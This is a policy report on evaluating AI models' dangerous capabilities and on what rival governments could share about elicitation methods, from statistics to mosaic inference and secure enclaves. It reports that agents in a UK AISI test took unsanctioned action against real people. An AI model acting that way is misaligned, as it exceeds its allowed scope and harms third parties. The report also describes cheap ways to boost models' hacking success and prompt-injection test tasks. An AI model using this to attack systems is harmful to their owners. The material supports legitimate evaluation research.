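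The toolkit's advantage also shrank quickly. In the earlier tests, no model completed an attack on any of the ten networks without it. By January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks with only standard open-source tools, according to Anthropic's post *AI Models on Realistic Cyber Ranges*, as quoted in botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026). A government that withheld such a scaffold might gain about a year before models using standard tools could match part of its advantage.

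Training can also add capability, and can do so cheaply. Wei and colleagues tested how far an attacker could improve one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, with no outside expertise and eight hours on a single advanced chip. They tried more attempts, longer attempts, prompts that the model revised after each failure, scaffolds that it redesigned, and further training on its own successes. The model initially solved 58% of 36 puzzles from a hacking contest for high-school students on a single attempt. The best method raised this to above 80% for less than $36.

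The size of that gain depends on whether the attacker can start again. Wei and colleagues found the largest improvements in puzzles that an attacker can reset after a failure. Real targets often prevent this by locking accounts or blocking an intruder's IP address.

The training result is stronger evidence against the idea that methods are harmless. Wei and colleagues trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs on a separate set of practice puzzles, and it then did better on puzzles it had not seen. They used no hazardous data from outside, only the practice puzzles and an automatic check for success, both of which a cyber evaluation provides. An attacker with expert material could probably improve the model more.

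### Does the distinction hold?

The experiments support the distinction in clear cases such as a repaired grader, which changes only the score, and Incalmo, which changes what its user can do. Budgets, prompts and general scaffolds are harder to classify because their classification depends on who is using the model. A 50-million-token run only reveals what a state could already do, since a state would spend that much without being told to. But an amateur who had given up after a few low-budget attempts might succeed because of the advice to keep going.

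Even changing a setting can count as either revealing capability or adding it. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning to control costs. A tester or user who switched it back on would presumably get higher scores without inventing anything.

UK AISI allows for this when it uses elicitation to represent different attackers, who vary in technical skill, specialist knowledge and computing power. Governments deciding what to share could similarly ask whether the particular recipient would have used the technique anyway. China's leading developers already run long tasks and build general scaffolds, so instructions for doing so would add little. A working attack scaffold, or a tested recipe for training a model to hack, could save them real effort. By this standard, governments would share general elicitation techniques and withhold those built for attack.

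None of these studies measured the gain from sharing methods. To do that, researchers would have to give one skilled team's methods to another and see how much the second team improved. These studies all compared a weaker method with a stronger one, which overstates what a competent rival would gain if it already had a method in between.

### The danger of testing too weakly

The main argument for sharing elicitation methods is that weak tests make dangerous models look safe. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. It also found that success on its cyber tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. If the example followed that pattern, a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would see a success rate of about 17%. A government that acts at 20% would then wrongly conclude that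 the model was below the threshold.

The error is likely to grow, because newer models make better use of large budgets. One recent model could handle cyber tasks of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and around 4 hours with 50 million. UK AISI estimated that the trend among models released over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that tested only with small budgets would therefore underestimate what models can do and how fast they are improving.

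A rival's testing mistake matters to everyone if it leads to the release of an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies and, as UK AISI notes, users can remove the safeguards. If a Chinese developer underestimated what such a model could do, criminals could use it against American hospitals as easily as against Chinese ones. An American developer could make the same mistake. Each government therefore has a selfish reason to want the other to test well, even if they don't trust each other otherwise.

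The experiments support only part of this argument. They show that weak methods can understate capability by a wide margin, but not that a weak test has led a developer to release a dangerous model, or that a stronger test would have prevented the release. A developer under commercial pressure might release the model anyway.

Good testers also leave some capability undiscovered. UK AISI says its comparison of open-weight models probably underestimated them slightly, because it did not tailor its methods to each one. Outside testers often depend on the developer to tell them whether their methods are adequate. METR's judgement that further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk relied partly on what OpenAI told it about elicitation. It is therefore already normal for developers to share some information about elicitation with testers they trust. UK AISI has called for "spaces to responsibly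 exchange best practices" and says it shares its work on budgets with international partners, though it doesn't name them.

Much of the benefit would come from the techniques that are safest to share. The jump from 2 hours to 14 hours, for example, came from a larger budget rather than a secret technique. Incalmo is an exception, because the method most useful for judging the danger also adds the most to it. Testers without a purpose-built attack scaffold would have concluded that Sonnet 4 could rarely attack a network of dozens of machines, when an attacker who built one could have succeeded nearly every time. A government might avoid this problem by withholding the code, telling its rival how large the gain was, and advising it to build its own scaffold or leave a wide safety margin. The rival would still learn that a scaffold was worth building.

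### The same skill in attack and defence

Incalmo and the Princeton work of Wei and colleagues are good evidence for the objection that elicitation techniques are dual-use. In both, researchers spent a few dollars to make a model much more successful at attacks, without changing the model itself. They are weaker evidence that sharing such techniques would help a rival state, which has its own experts and can download both teams' code.

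Singer and colleagues released Incalmo because they believe earlier dual-use security tools have helped defenders more than attackers, and they expect the same of Incalmo. They also told leading developers about their results so that the companies could watch for this kind of misuse. They did not measure who benefited from Incalmo.

There is some direct evidence that defenders can use the same methods. UK AISI directed several leading models at its own systems, and all of them found weaknesses worth fixing. It expects that they would find more with larger budgets. An organisation that attacks its own network can repair it before anyone else gets in, so a technique that raises an offensive score can be useful to defenders as well as criminals.

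Spending more tokens may help less with investigating an attack than with carrying one out. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares spending on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, with spending on BOTS v1, in which agents investigate evidence of an attack. Success on Cybench rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, the best score came from a model that spent relatively little, and runs that cost more did not reliably do better. The comparison covers only two benchmarks, and the analysis imposed lower budgets on completed runs instead of running new ones. Still, it suggests that advice to spend more tokens could help attackers more than investigators, who mainly need to find the right records.

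Stronger elicitation also calls for stronger containment. In July 2026, agents that UK AISI was testing with open internet access and some safety filters disabled took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

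## Joint government tests and shared measurement standards

Some governments already share evaluation methods with one another, mostly through the Network. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member. The members ran three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025, and have since published common guidance.

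### How the Network changed

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the Network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST. The Network was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI. The Network also dropped the word in December, after a meeting in San Diego. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government announced the new name, a stronger focus on the science of measurement, and a coordinating role for Britain.

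Governments can agree on measurement more easily than on safety, because they can calculate an error bar the same way without agreeing on which results are dangerous. But the work has a political purpose, at least for the United States. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the network to further practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That presumably includes China's influence, so Washington has treated common standards partly as a way to compete with China, even though it now wants to exchange best practices with China.

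### Ten languages, two models

The first joint exercise took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and the second in Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Both were meant to refine the members' testing practice.

The Paris exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore led the work, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists every member of the Network except the United States as a participant. The testers gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts came from public collections and covered privacy, intellectual property,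 violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions.

Singapore ran all the prompts and had a third model judge the answers. People in the participating institutes then judged the answers in their own languages, and overruled the model where they disagreed with it. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, but stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Some answers were hard to score because they began with a warning and then gave partial instructions. Annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

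Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests with slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether that affected the results. Singapore ran the English prompts three times and the Japanese ones twice. It found the runs consistent enough to score only one, though Vij and colleagues recommend several runs in future.

The Network published the prompts and the names of the two models but withheld which model got which score, even though the risks were mild. Anyone could download the models and rerun the prompts, so the Network probably withheld this out of courtesy to the developers rather than for security.

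Participants in a joint test can also end up following a method that others designed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classes Kenya's part in the exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan experts annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. A large rival state would be unlikely to accept such a role, so before a joint test with one, the participants would probably need to agree on what to measure.

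### Agents that leak information or commit fraud

The third exercise tested AI agents, and the Network published the results when it met in Vancouver in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, list the same nine participants as in Paris, again without the United States. They stress that the models' results were not the main focus. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), likewise says the aim was better testing methods, "not ranking models". The published results identify the models only by letter.

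Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as creating a fake identity. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send private data to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests that were easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so nothing the agents did affected the outside world.

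Annotators in the participating countries read the full record of each attempt and marked it pass or fail. Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and Model B, a smaller open-weight one, passed 23%. The best results in the Paris exercise were much higher, at around 99%. The models and tasks were different, but the gap suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

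Two other models also judged the attempts. Depending on the language, the better judge disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36% of tasks and the worse one on 23 to 41%. In one case, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classified the request as harmless. They were usually more lenient than the annotators, but in Mandarin both were stricter. If two governments relied on the same automated judge, one testing in English and the other in Mandarin, they could mistake the judge's bias for a difference between their models.

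A safe-looking score could also reflect incompetence. On the tasks about sensitive information, Model B's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers who read the Farsi records found that the agents often failed to operate the translated tools. They suspected that the models were also worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

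France and South Korea also tried their own variations. The judge was originally instructed to work out the type of task, which the testers already knew. France removed that step and asked whether the agent's tools had failed. South Korea varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. It ran Model A at 11 temperatures, five times each, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, except in the fraud tasks. Its testers thought the judge's errors might explain that exception.

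### Agents that attack computers

In the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse them. The tests used two public sets of capture-the-flag tasks, the 79 tasks in Intercode and the 40 harder tasks in Cybench. The testers used CAISI's version of Cybench, although the United States did not take part. Model E solved roughly two-thirds of the Intercode tasks and a tenth of the Cybench tasks, and Model F did somewhat worse on both. Both models have open weights.

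The institutes agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a temperature of 0.7 and access to a command line and Python. Each then varied different settings while holding the rest constant. The choice of puzzle set had the largest effect. The prompts they tried made no significant difference, and neither did removing a single tool, because the agents usually found a simple workaround.

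Higher temperatures made Model E worse but hardly affected Model F. (The closing recommendations swap the two models, apparently by mistake.) This is probably because the testers had set Model F to exclude improbable words, which limits how random its output can be, but had left Model E unrestricted. Two governments that agree on a temperature of 0.7 may therefore still test under different conditions unless they also agree on settings like this one.

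Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens led to almost no additional successes, but UK AISI's later tests showed that leading models gained a great deal from much higher limits. A shared standard fixed at 2.5 million would have been out of date within a year. Seah and colleagues had warned that their result might not hold for stronger models, and recommended that testers instead find the point at which extra tokens stop helping and set the limit above it.

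The institutes also searched the records for reasons the agents had failed. Model E got stuck repeating nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in 55% of its attempts. Model F explicitly gave up in about 40% of its failed attempts. Some failures were caused by errors in the tests. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's. Many of those tasks were still solvable, so the faults did not necessarily cause the failures, but they may have led the testers to underestimate both models.

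### Sharing statistical practice

The Network's members also want one another's numbers to mean the same thing. The basic tool is the standard error, which indicates how much a score would vary if the tester drew a different set of similar tasks. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. Testers usually report a 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, in this case from roughly 50% to 70%.

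The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five near-copies, and the model always solves either all five in a group or none. The tester then has only 20 independent results, so the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or about 11 points, and the interval runs from roughly 39% to 81%. If results within a group are only partly correlated, the tester can multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)r), where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation between results within it. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 8.5 points.

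The agent exercise had groups like these because each task appeared in nine languages. The standard error of Model A's 46% pass rate is somewhere between 1.3 points, which assumes all 1,404 versions are independent, and 4 points, which assumes the nine versions of a task always produce the same result.

Comparisons between models have a similar problem. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department, gives the example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. Their confidence intervals overlap, so the second may not be better. Testers can often learn more by comparing the models task by task, since both will tend to fail on the hard tasks. For example, one model might solve 60 of 100 tasks and another 70. If they took separate sets of tasks, the 10-point difference would have a standard error of 6.7 points, so it would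 be weak evidence that the second model is better. If they took the same set, and the second solved 14 tasks that the first missed but missed 4 that the first solved, the standard error would fall to 4.1 points and the evidence would be fairly strong.

With item response theory, evaluators can compare models that took different tests. On the scale described earlier, a model solves about 24% of tasks 200 points above its ability and 76% of those 200 points below it.

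Suppose two governments each have a private set of tasks, with all the tasks within a set equally difficult, and run the same open-weight model on both sets. They assign this model an ability of 1,000. It solves 50% of one government's tasks, so those have a difficulty of 1,000, and 24% of the other's, so those have a difficulty of 1,200. A new model that solves 76% of the easier set has an ability of 1,200, so it should solve about half of the harder set.

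In principle, two rivals could use this method to put their results on one scale without showing each other any tasks. This would work only if both sets of tasks tested the same skill, both sides got comparable effort out of the models, and each side believed the scores the other reported.

Estimates of difficulty can also help identify faulty tasks, and they may differ from what people expect. When NIST applied a related method to 22 models, it found that experts' difficulty labels for a set of science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. If the same is true of hacking, UK AISI's grading of cyber tasks by the human expertise they require may be a poor guide to which tasks models will solve next.

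In the cybersecurity strand, the institutes used a related but more elaborate method. UK AISI's HiBayES package estimates the effects of the model, the task and each setting together. It also accounts for how tasks are grouped into benchmarks, so that ten attempts at one puzzle don't count as ten different puzzles. Even with ten attempts per task, the uncertainty remained wide once the testers divided the results by setting, so prompts or tools may have had a modest effect even though the testers found no significant one.

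### Software and written guidance

Two open-source packages run most of these tests. Singapore used its own package, Moonshot, for the multilingual exercise and the strand on leaks and fraud, while the cybersecurity strand used UK AISI's Inspect. Both packages include many public benchmarks. Singapore added the datasets and measures from the Paris exercise to Moonshot, so anyone, including Chinese testers, can repeat the work.

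The written guidance is newer and less settled. In January 2026, NIST released draft practices for automated benchmark tests, which cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The Network's guidance still referred readers to that draft in July. NIST's statistical report, *NIST AI 800-3*, is finished and was published in February.

The NAAIMES document also gives advice on elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: a handful for first experiments, about 70 to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the reported score. Otherwise testers may tune their methods to the particular questions and overestimate the model's ability. Scoring on fewer tasks makes the result less precise. A tester with 100 tasks who keeps 25 for the final score would have a standard error of 9.8 percentage points at a 60% success rate, twice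 that of the full set.

The document also tells testers to record whether safeguards were on and, if they tried to bypass them, which methods they used and how well those worked. The ten governments were willing to publish general instructions for eliciting capability, but not tested procedures for a particular model. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to focus particularly on agents next, which will bring them closer to the sensitive techniques.

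ISED's guide recommends openness by default, with the level of detail depending on the audience. The public should get enough to understand a result without being able to misuse it. Trusted bodies, such as governments and the Network's members, can receive more sensitive information under controls, and developers may need full details of the weaknesses in their own models. The guide would mostly withhold details of test design: datasets with dangerous content, techniques for defeating safeguards, and questions that models might learn from. For a dangerous dataset, it suggests describing how the testers built and checked it, perhaps with invented examples.

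A tester who followed the guide would often publish a model's score and keep part of the method private, so the guide's line between what to share and what to withhold differs from the one between methods and findings. The guide doesn't explain how to treat a rival government. China is outside the Network, so a cautious official would probably give its government only what the public gets.

### Friendly partners and mild risks

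The participants had little reason to hide anything from one another, because the exercises used public benchmarks, tasks adapted from them, and ten fraud tasks that Kenya wrote. No one tested whether a model could help make a weapon. The cybersecurity strand came closest to testing a dangerous capability, but its puzzles were public and the models solved few of the hard ones. The Network's experience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a shared method could help a partner build something harmful, or if a partner had a motive to report a false score.

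Rivals may also find it hard to share methods without sharing transcripts. Participants in the agent exercise learned about the incompetent Farsi agents, the misnamed file and the lenient judges by examining the models' transcripts. Allies can exchange these freely when the test is about fraud and the tools are simulated. In a weapons test, a rival would probably receive only the design and the statistical rules, and would miss many such errors. The two sides could first practise on a harmless task and exchange full transcripts from it, though some faults would appear only in the real test.

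Allies seem to do their more sensitive work in smaller groups. For example, Britain and the United States measured the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, together rather than through the Network.

Unofficial talks on testing and evaluating military AI offer one partial example of rivals discussing how to test dangerous technology. The talks lasted nearly two years and included experts from the United States, China, Europe, Asia and elsewhere, according to the American think tank CNAS (2024). The participants produced a document on model practices intended to make such systems safer and more secure. However, they were not negotiating for their governments, and every military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons.

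## What outsiders can infer from a shared test design

A rival that received only the design of a test for weapons-related capabilities could still learn something about the results. Testers choose and revise their tests based on what models have done, so a design contains clues to the findings. This is an example of the mosaic effect, in which someone pieces together a withheld fact from several items of information that each seemed harmless. American officials have used the idea for decades to justify keeping documents secret.

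### The mosaic theory in American secrecy law

In the 1970s, 27 people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued American officials, alleging that the National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted their international messages without warrants. They argued that the agency could admit or deny this without exposing its methods. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, called that argument naive. The judges thought modern intelligence gathering was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger work. A foreign organisation that had written to several of the plaintiffs could see whose messages the NSA had acquired and whose it had not, and work out which communications circuits the agency was monitoring.

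The same idea appears in the rules on classification. Under *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for secrecy and isn't apparent from the individual items. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause, and may not classify information to avoid embarrassment or when there is significant doubt about the need. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't stop a rival from combining a government's test design with scores that a developer published itself.

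Courts have usually accepted mosaic arguments. The Department of Justice's guide *Exemption 1* describes a 2003 case in which a court let the FBI withhold statistics about its intelligence collection because even aggregate figures could help hostile governments assess the bureau's capabilities. An average score on a dangerous-capability test is also an aggregate figure. In 2004, a court acknowledged that the mosaic theory might seem to "cast too wide a net" but accepted it.

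The law student David Pozen argued in the Yale Law Journal that the theory is by its nature especially prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*. One reason is that it is hard to disprove. A judge who sees one harmless document can't know what else a foreign intelligence service has, so almost any document could be the piece it is missing. An agency also doesn't have to prove that harm would follow. According to the Department of Justice's current guide, courts expect predictions of harm to be somewhat speculative. Defense Media Network reports that a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition considers the theory ambiguous enough to justify withholding almost anything the government calls dangerous.

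In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) writes that nobody disputes insignificant information can become significant in combination, but that agencies usually cite this to justify withholding something in particular. A classification guide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists favors classifying the specific items that give the secret away rather than the compilation. In AI evaluation, a tester following this approach would have to identify the revealing detail, such as the date it added a task, and could share the rest.

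In the mid-to-late 1970s, the FBI ran "Operation Mosaic" to test how well such inferences work. FBI director William Webster described the exercise in a 1982 article. He explained how someone could uncover sensitive sources by combining innocuous released records with personal knowledge or with records released at a different time, according to FindLaw's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*. The exercise was not disinterested; the Department of Justice's summary of *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018) calls it a "research and public relations effort".

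### Clues in a test design

The choice of tasks is one clue to what the testers' models can do, because testers have little reason to spend money on tasks that every model will fail or every model will pass. If a government asked a rival for advice on building a simulated power station for models to attack, the rival might guess that the government's models had begun to complete attacks on simulated office networks.

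A continuing exchange of test methods would reveal more than a single package, because changes to a test are often more revealing than the original. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists Cybench, the set of 40 hacking tasks used in the Network's joint exercise, as a "historical" benchmark. Its current tests include CTF-Archive, which CAISI built from 285 difficult challenges. Someone who saw only this list could guess that Cybench had become too easy for the best models. The guess is harmless here because CAISI publishes the scores. But if a government kept its scores secret and sent a rival each new version of a test, the rival could match the dates of harder versions to the dates when developers finished new models.

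Thresholds can reveal findings even when the test is secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* allows developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the government can help choose those partners. An outsider who saw a developer offer a model first to selected banks and utilities might infer that the NSA's director had judged it over the threshold. This inference would be uncertain because the arrangement is voluntary and a developer may stagger a release for other reasons.

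A redaction shows outsiders where the tester found something worth hiding, and sometimes they can calculate the missing number from the published ones. Suppose a report redacts one of a model's scores on five equally weighted tests but gives the average of all five as 50%. If the other four average 40%, the missing score is 5 × 50 − 4 × 40, or 90%.

A report may also leave out a whole subject. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, has a section on the model's cybersecurity capabilities but none on its biological weapons capabilities. In biology, CAISI measured only how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. Readers can't tell from the report alone whether CAISI tested the capability and withheld the result or never ran the test.

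Outsiders can infer less from a missing report when missing reports are common. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to OrangeSlices' *DoC NIST's CAISI signs agreements regarding frontier AI national security testing*. If it publishes only a small fraction of them, the lack of a report on one model is weak evidence about that model, but it would be a warning if CAISI always published reassuring results.

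### How weak clues add up

Invented numbers show how much a rival could learn. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an unreleased model has crossed a dangerous threshold. It then learns that the tester has added a harder tier of tasks. From the tester's past behaviour, it estimates that this would happen with probability 0.8 if the model had crossed the threshold, and 0.2 if it had not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model crossed is now

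(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

The rival then sees that the tester has redacted a passage of its report. The rival puts the chance of a redaction at 0.9 if the model crossed the threshold and 0.3 if it did not. The same calculation raises the rival's estimate that the model crossed from 31% to 57%. Both clues were needed to bring the estimate above 50%.

The absence of a clue is also informative. The table shows the rival's estimate once it knows about both.

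| Harder tier added? | Passage redacted? | Chance that the model crossed |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.4% |
| No | Yes | 8% |
| Yes | No | 6% |
| Yes | Yes | 57% |

Many weak clues can matter as much as a few strong ones. If an outsider starts with a 10% estimate that the model crossed a capability threshold, a clue that is twice as likely if it did as if it didn't would raise that estimate to 18%. Five independent clues of that strength would raise it to 78%.

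The calculation assumes that the clues are independent. If the redacted passage only described the harder tier, every new tier would come with a redaction, so the redaction would add nothing and the estimate should stay at 31%. Most clues about a test share causes, such as a single meeting at which officials became worried, so a rival that multiplied them all together would become overconfident. It would also have to estimate the probabilities from few past evaluations. Testers also add harder tasks for ordinary reasons, such as models having seen the old ones in training.

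The final estimate also depends on the starting one. After the same two clues, a rival whose spies had already put the chance at 50% would raise it to 92%, while one that began at 1% would raise it to 11%.

Calculations like these partly answer Pozen's criticism. An official who wants to withhold a test design because of the mosaic effect could state which clues the design contains, what a rival probably believes already and how far the clues would change that belief. The numbers would be guesses, but another official with access to the same secrets could challenge them. The first official should also explain why the rival couldn't run its own tests on the model, as it could if the weights were open.

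### Predicting a withheld score

Item response theory lets anyone who knows a model's ability score and a task's difficulty predict more directly how often the model will solve the task, without seeing the test. On the scale described earlier, a model that scores 400 points above a task's difficulty should solve it about 91% of the time.

A government might reveal the difficulty of a private test by publishing a rival's score on it. Suppose an American tester reports that a Chinese open-weight model solved 24% of a private set of cyber tasks, but withholds an American model's score on the same set. An outsider can estimate the withheld score without seeing the private tasks. Anyone can run the Chinese model on public tasks to estimate its ability. If that ability is 1,000, the private tasks must have a difficulty of about 1,200. If the American model's published scores imply an ability of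 1,600, it is 400 points above the private tasks and should solve about 91% of them.

The prediction depends on the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of two private test sets: a single skill, private tasks of equal difficulty, comparable effort and accurate scores. It also assumes that neither model learned the public tasks in training.

If the estimate of the American model's ability is off by 100 points either way, the prediction ranges from 85% to 95%, which may still be close enough for a rival's purposes. The same error matters more when a model and a task are evenly matched, because the prediction then ranges from 36% to 64%.

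The assumption about effort often fails. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the prompt its developer recommends, the model scored 5 to 10% lower. An outsider who can test only the public version of an American model, with its safeguards on, might also measure a lower cyber ability than CAISI would, and so underestimate the withheld score.

CAISI has used item response theory to estimate a missing result. Its report gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 32% on the harder "Diamond" version of CTF-Archive, which CAISI imputed from a subset of the tasks. CAISI says it chose the simplest form of the theory partly because it predicts well. This is some evidence that the method can work, but CAISI had real results on part of the test, which an outsider would not have, and it reports no full run to compare with the estimate.

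The same report has enough figures to check roughly what an outsider could do. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of the CTF-Archive Diamond tasks, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 65.6%. On ExploitBench, the set of real browser vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%. If all the tasks within each benchmark were equally difficult and both benchmarks tested the same skill, Mythos Preview should have scored about 35% on ExploitBench, but CAISI measured 57.2%.

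The formula doesn't quite fit ExploitBench, because ExploitBench gives partial credit. But an error of 22 points is large, and the prediction also put the two models in the wrong order. Mythos Preview is apparently better at writing attack code than its results on hacking puzzles suggest, and a rival relying on the puzzles would have missed this. That is somewhat reassuring for a government that withholds its most specialised tests. A rival with results from many benchmarks and models, as CAISI has, could probably make better predictions than this two-model comparison allows.

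### Fixed tests and batched reports

The most direct remedy is to make the design independent of the results. The Justice Department's older guide cites a 2004 case, *Bassiouni v. CIA*, in which the CIA admitted that it held records but refused to list or count them. The appeals court reasoned that when a pattern of answers would reveal secrets, "the only way to keep secrets is to maintain silence uniformly". For AI, this would mean giving every model the same tests and redacting the same parts of every report. If the tester adds a harder tier every January whatever the results, a rival learns nothing from the new tier and keeps its estimate at 10%.

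A fixed battery costs money because the tester has to run expensive biology tests on models that are obviously too weak to pass them. It also goes out of date. If a model solves every task in March, the tester must either wait until January to find out how much more it can do, or run harder tasks in secret and leave them out of the shared design. Uniform redaction also hurts the public, because the tester must hide reassuring results along with alarming ones.

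As a compromise, the tester could add harder tiers fairly often even when no model has crossed the threshold. If it did so half the time in those cases, instead of a fifth of the time, a new tier would raise the rival's estimate from 10% to 15% rather than 31%. The tester would have to write many tasks that it doesn't yet need.

Batched release hides which model prompted a change. Suppose the tester evaluates four models, each with an independent 10% chance of having crossed the threshold. The tester adds a harder tier with probability 0.8 if at least one model crossed and 0.2 if none did. When the tester announces a harder tier, the rival's estimate that any particular model crossed rises only from 10% to 20%, but its estimate that at least one crossed rises from 34% to 68%. Batching therefore helps protect a company whose model did something alarming. It does much less to hide how far a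 country's developers as a group have progressed, which may be what a rival state most wants to know.

Waiting to share a test design helps only if the information it reveals loses its value in the meantime. A rival that learns in December what a model could do in March can no longer use the finding to decide whether to steal that model before its release. Defenders also learn of the finding months later, though the tester could warn them privately. The delayed design may also be too old to help the rival test its newest models, which was the purpose of sharing it.

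### Private test sets and secure enclaves

Keeping the tasks private protects their content, but outsiders can still draw the inference from published scores described above, and even a short description of the tasks can be revealing. CAISI's private cyber safeguards test contains 30 harmful requests, and its report lists the activities they cover, including sabotage, developing attack code and evading common defences. For the private biology test, the report gives neither the number of questions nor their topics. A rival learns much less from the vaguer description, but other scientists also have less basis for judging the test. Faults are also harder to find in private tests. Buchanan and colleagues could repair 28 tasks in Terminal-Bench because they could read them.

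A secure enclave is a part of a computer whose contents the hardware hides even from the machine's owner. One party could put its model in the enclave and the other its test, so that neither sees what the other contributed. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a trial that the non-profit OpenMined ran with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. It worked as follows:

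1. Each side supplied its confidential material and an invented substitute with the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the substitutes.
3. Both sides reviewed and signed the code. They could also check an attestation, a signed record of what software the enclave was running.
4. The real model and data went into the enclave through an encrypted channel. The researcher received the result, and the enclave was shut down and cleared.

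The whole process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material and running the test took just over one minute, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. The trial used public stand-ins for the confidential material. The model was GPT-2, which is old and small, and the test was five rows from a biology dataset. The trial therefore shows that two organisations can complete the procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure would protect a leading model.

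Trask and colleagues describe problems they had not yet solved. The researcher could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. A large model would need many enclaves working together, and the timing of messages between them could leak information about the model. Sharing a test between rivals adds another problem, because each side must read the evaluation code before it can safely approve it, and so sees any elicitation technique the other side has put in the code.

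An enclave also hides only its inputs, so whoever receives the score learns the finding. The parties could agree to release less, such as only whether the model passed a threshold, but a government may want to withhold even that. Repeated tests can also reveal results on individual tasks. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and then 59 when one task is left out, the recipient knows that it solved the missing task. The parties would therefore need to limit the number of runs as well as what each run releases.

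CAISI works with OpenMined under a research agreement that NIST announced in March in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). NIST gives effects on the workforce and productivity as examples of what the work might measure, and the announcement doesn't mention weapons tests or rival governments.

A rival would also have to trust the hardware. In the trial, Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that confirmed the enclave was genuine. Trask and colleagues point out that anyone could run such a service, but the parties would still have to trust whoever ran it, and the system relies on keys built into the chips. Beijing might reasonably hesitate to run an unreleased Chinese model on an American chip on the word of two American companies, and Washington would have the same worry about Chinese hardware.

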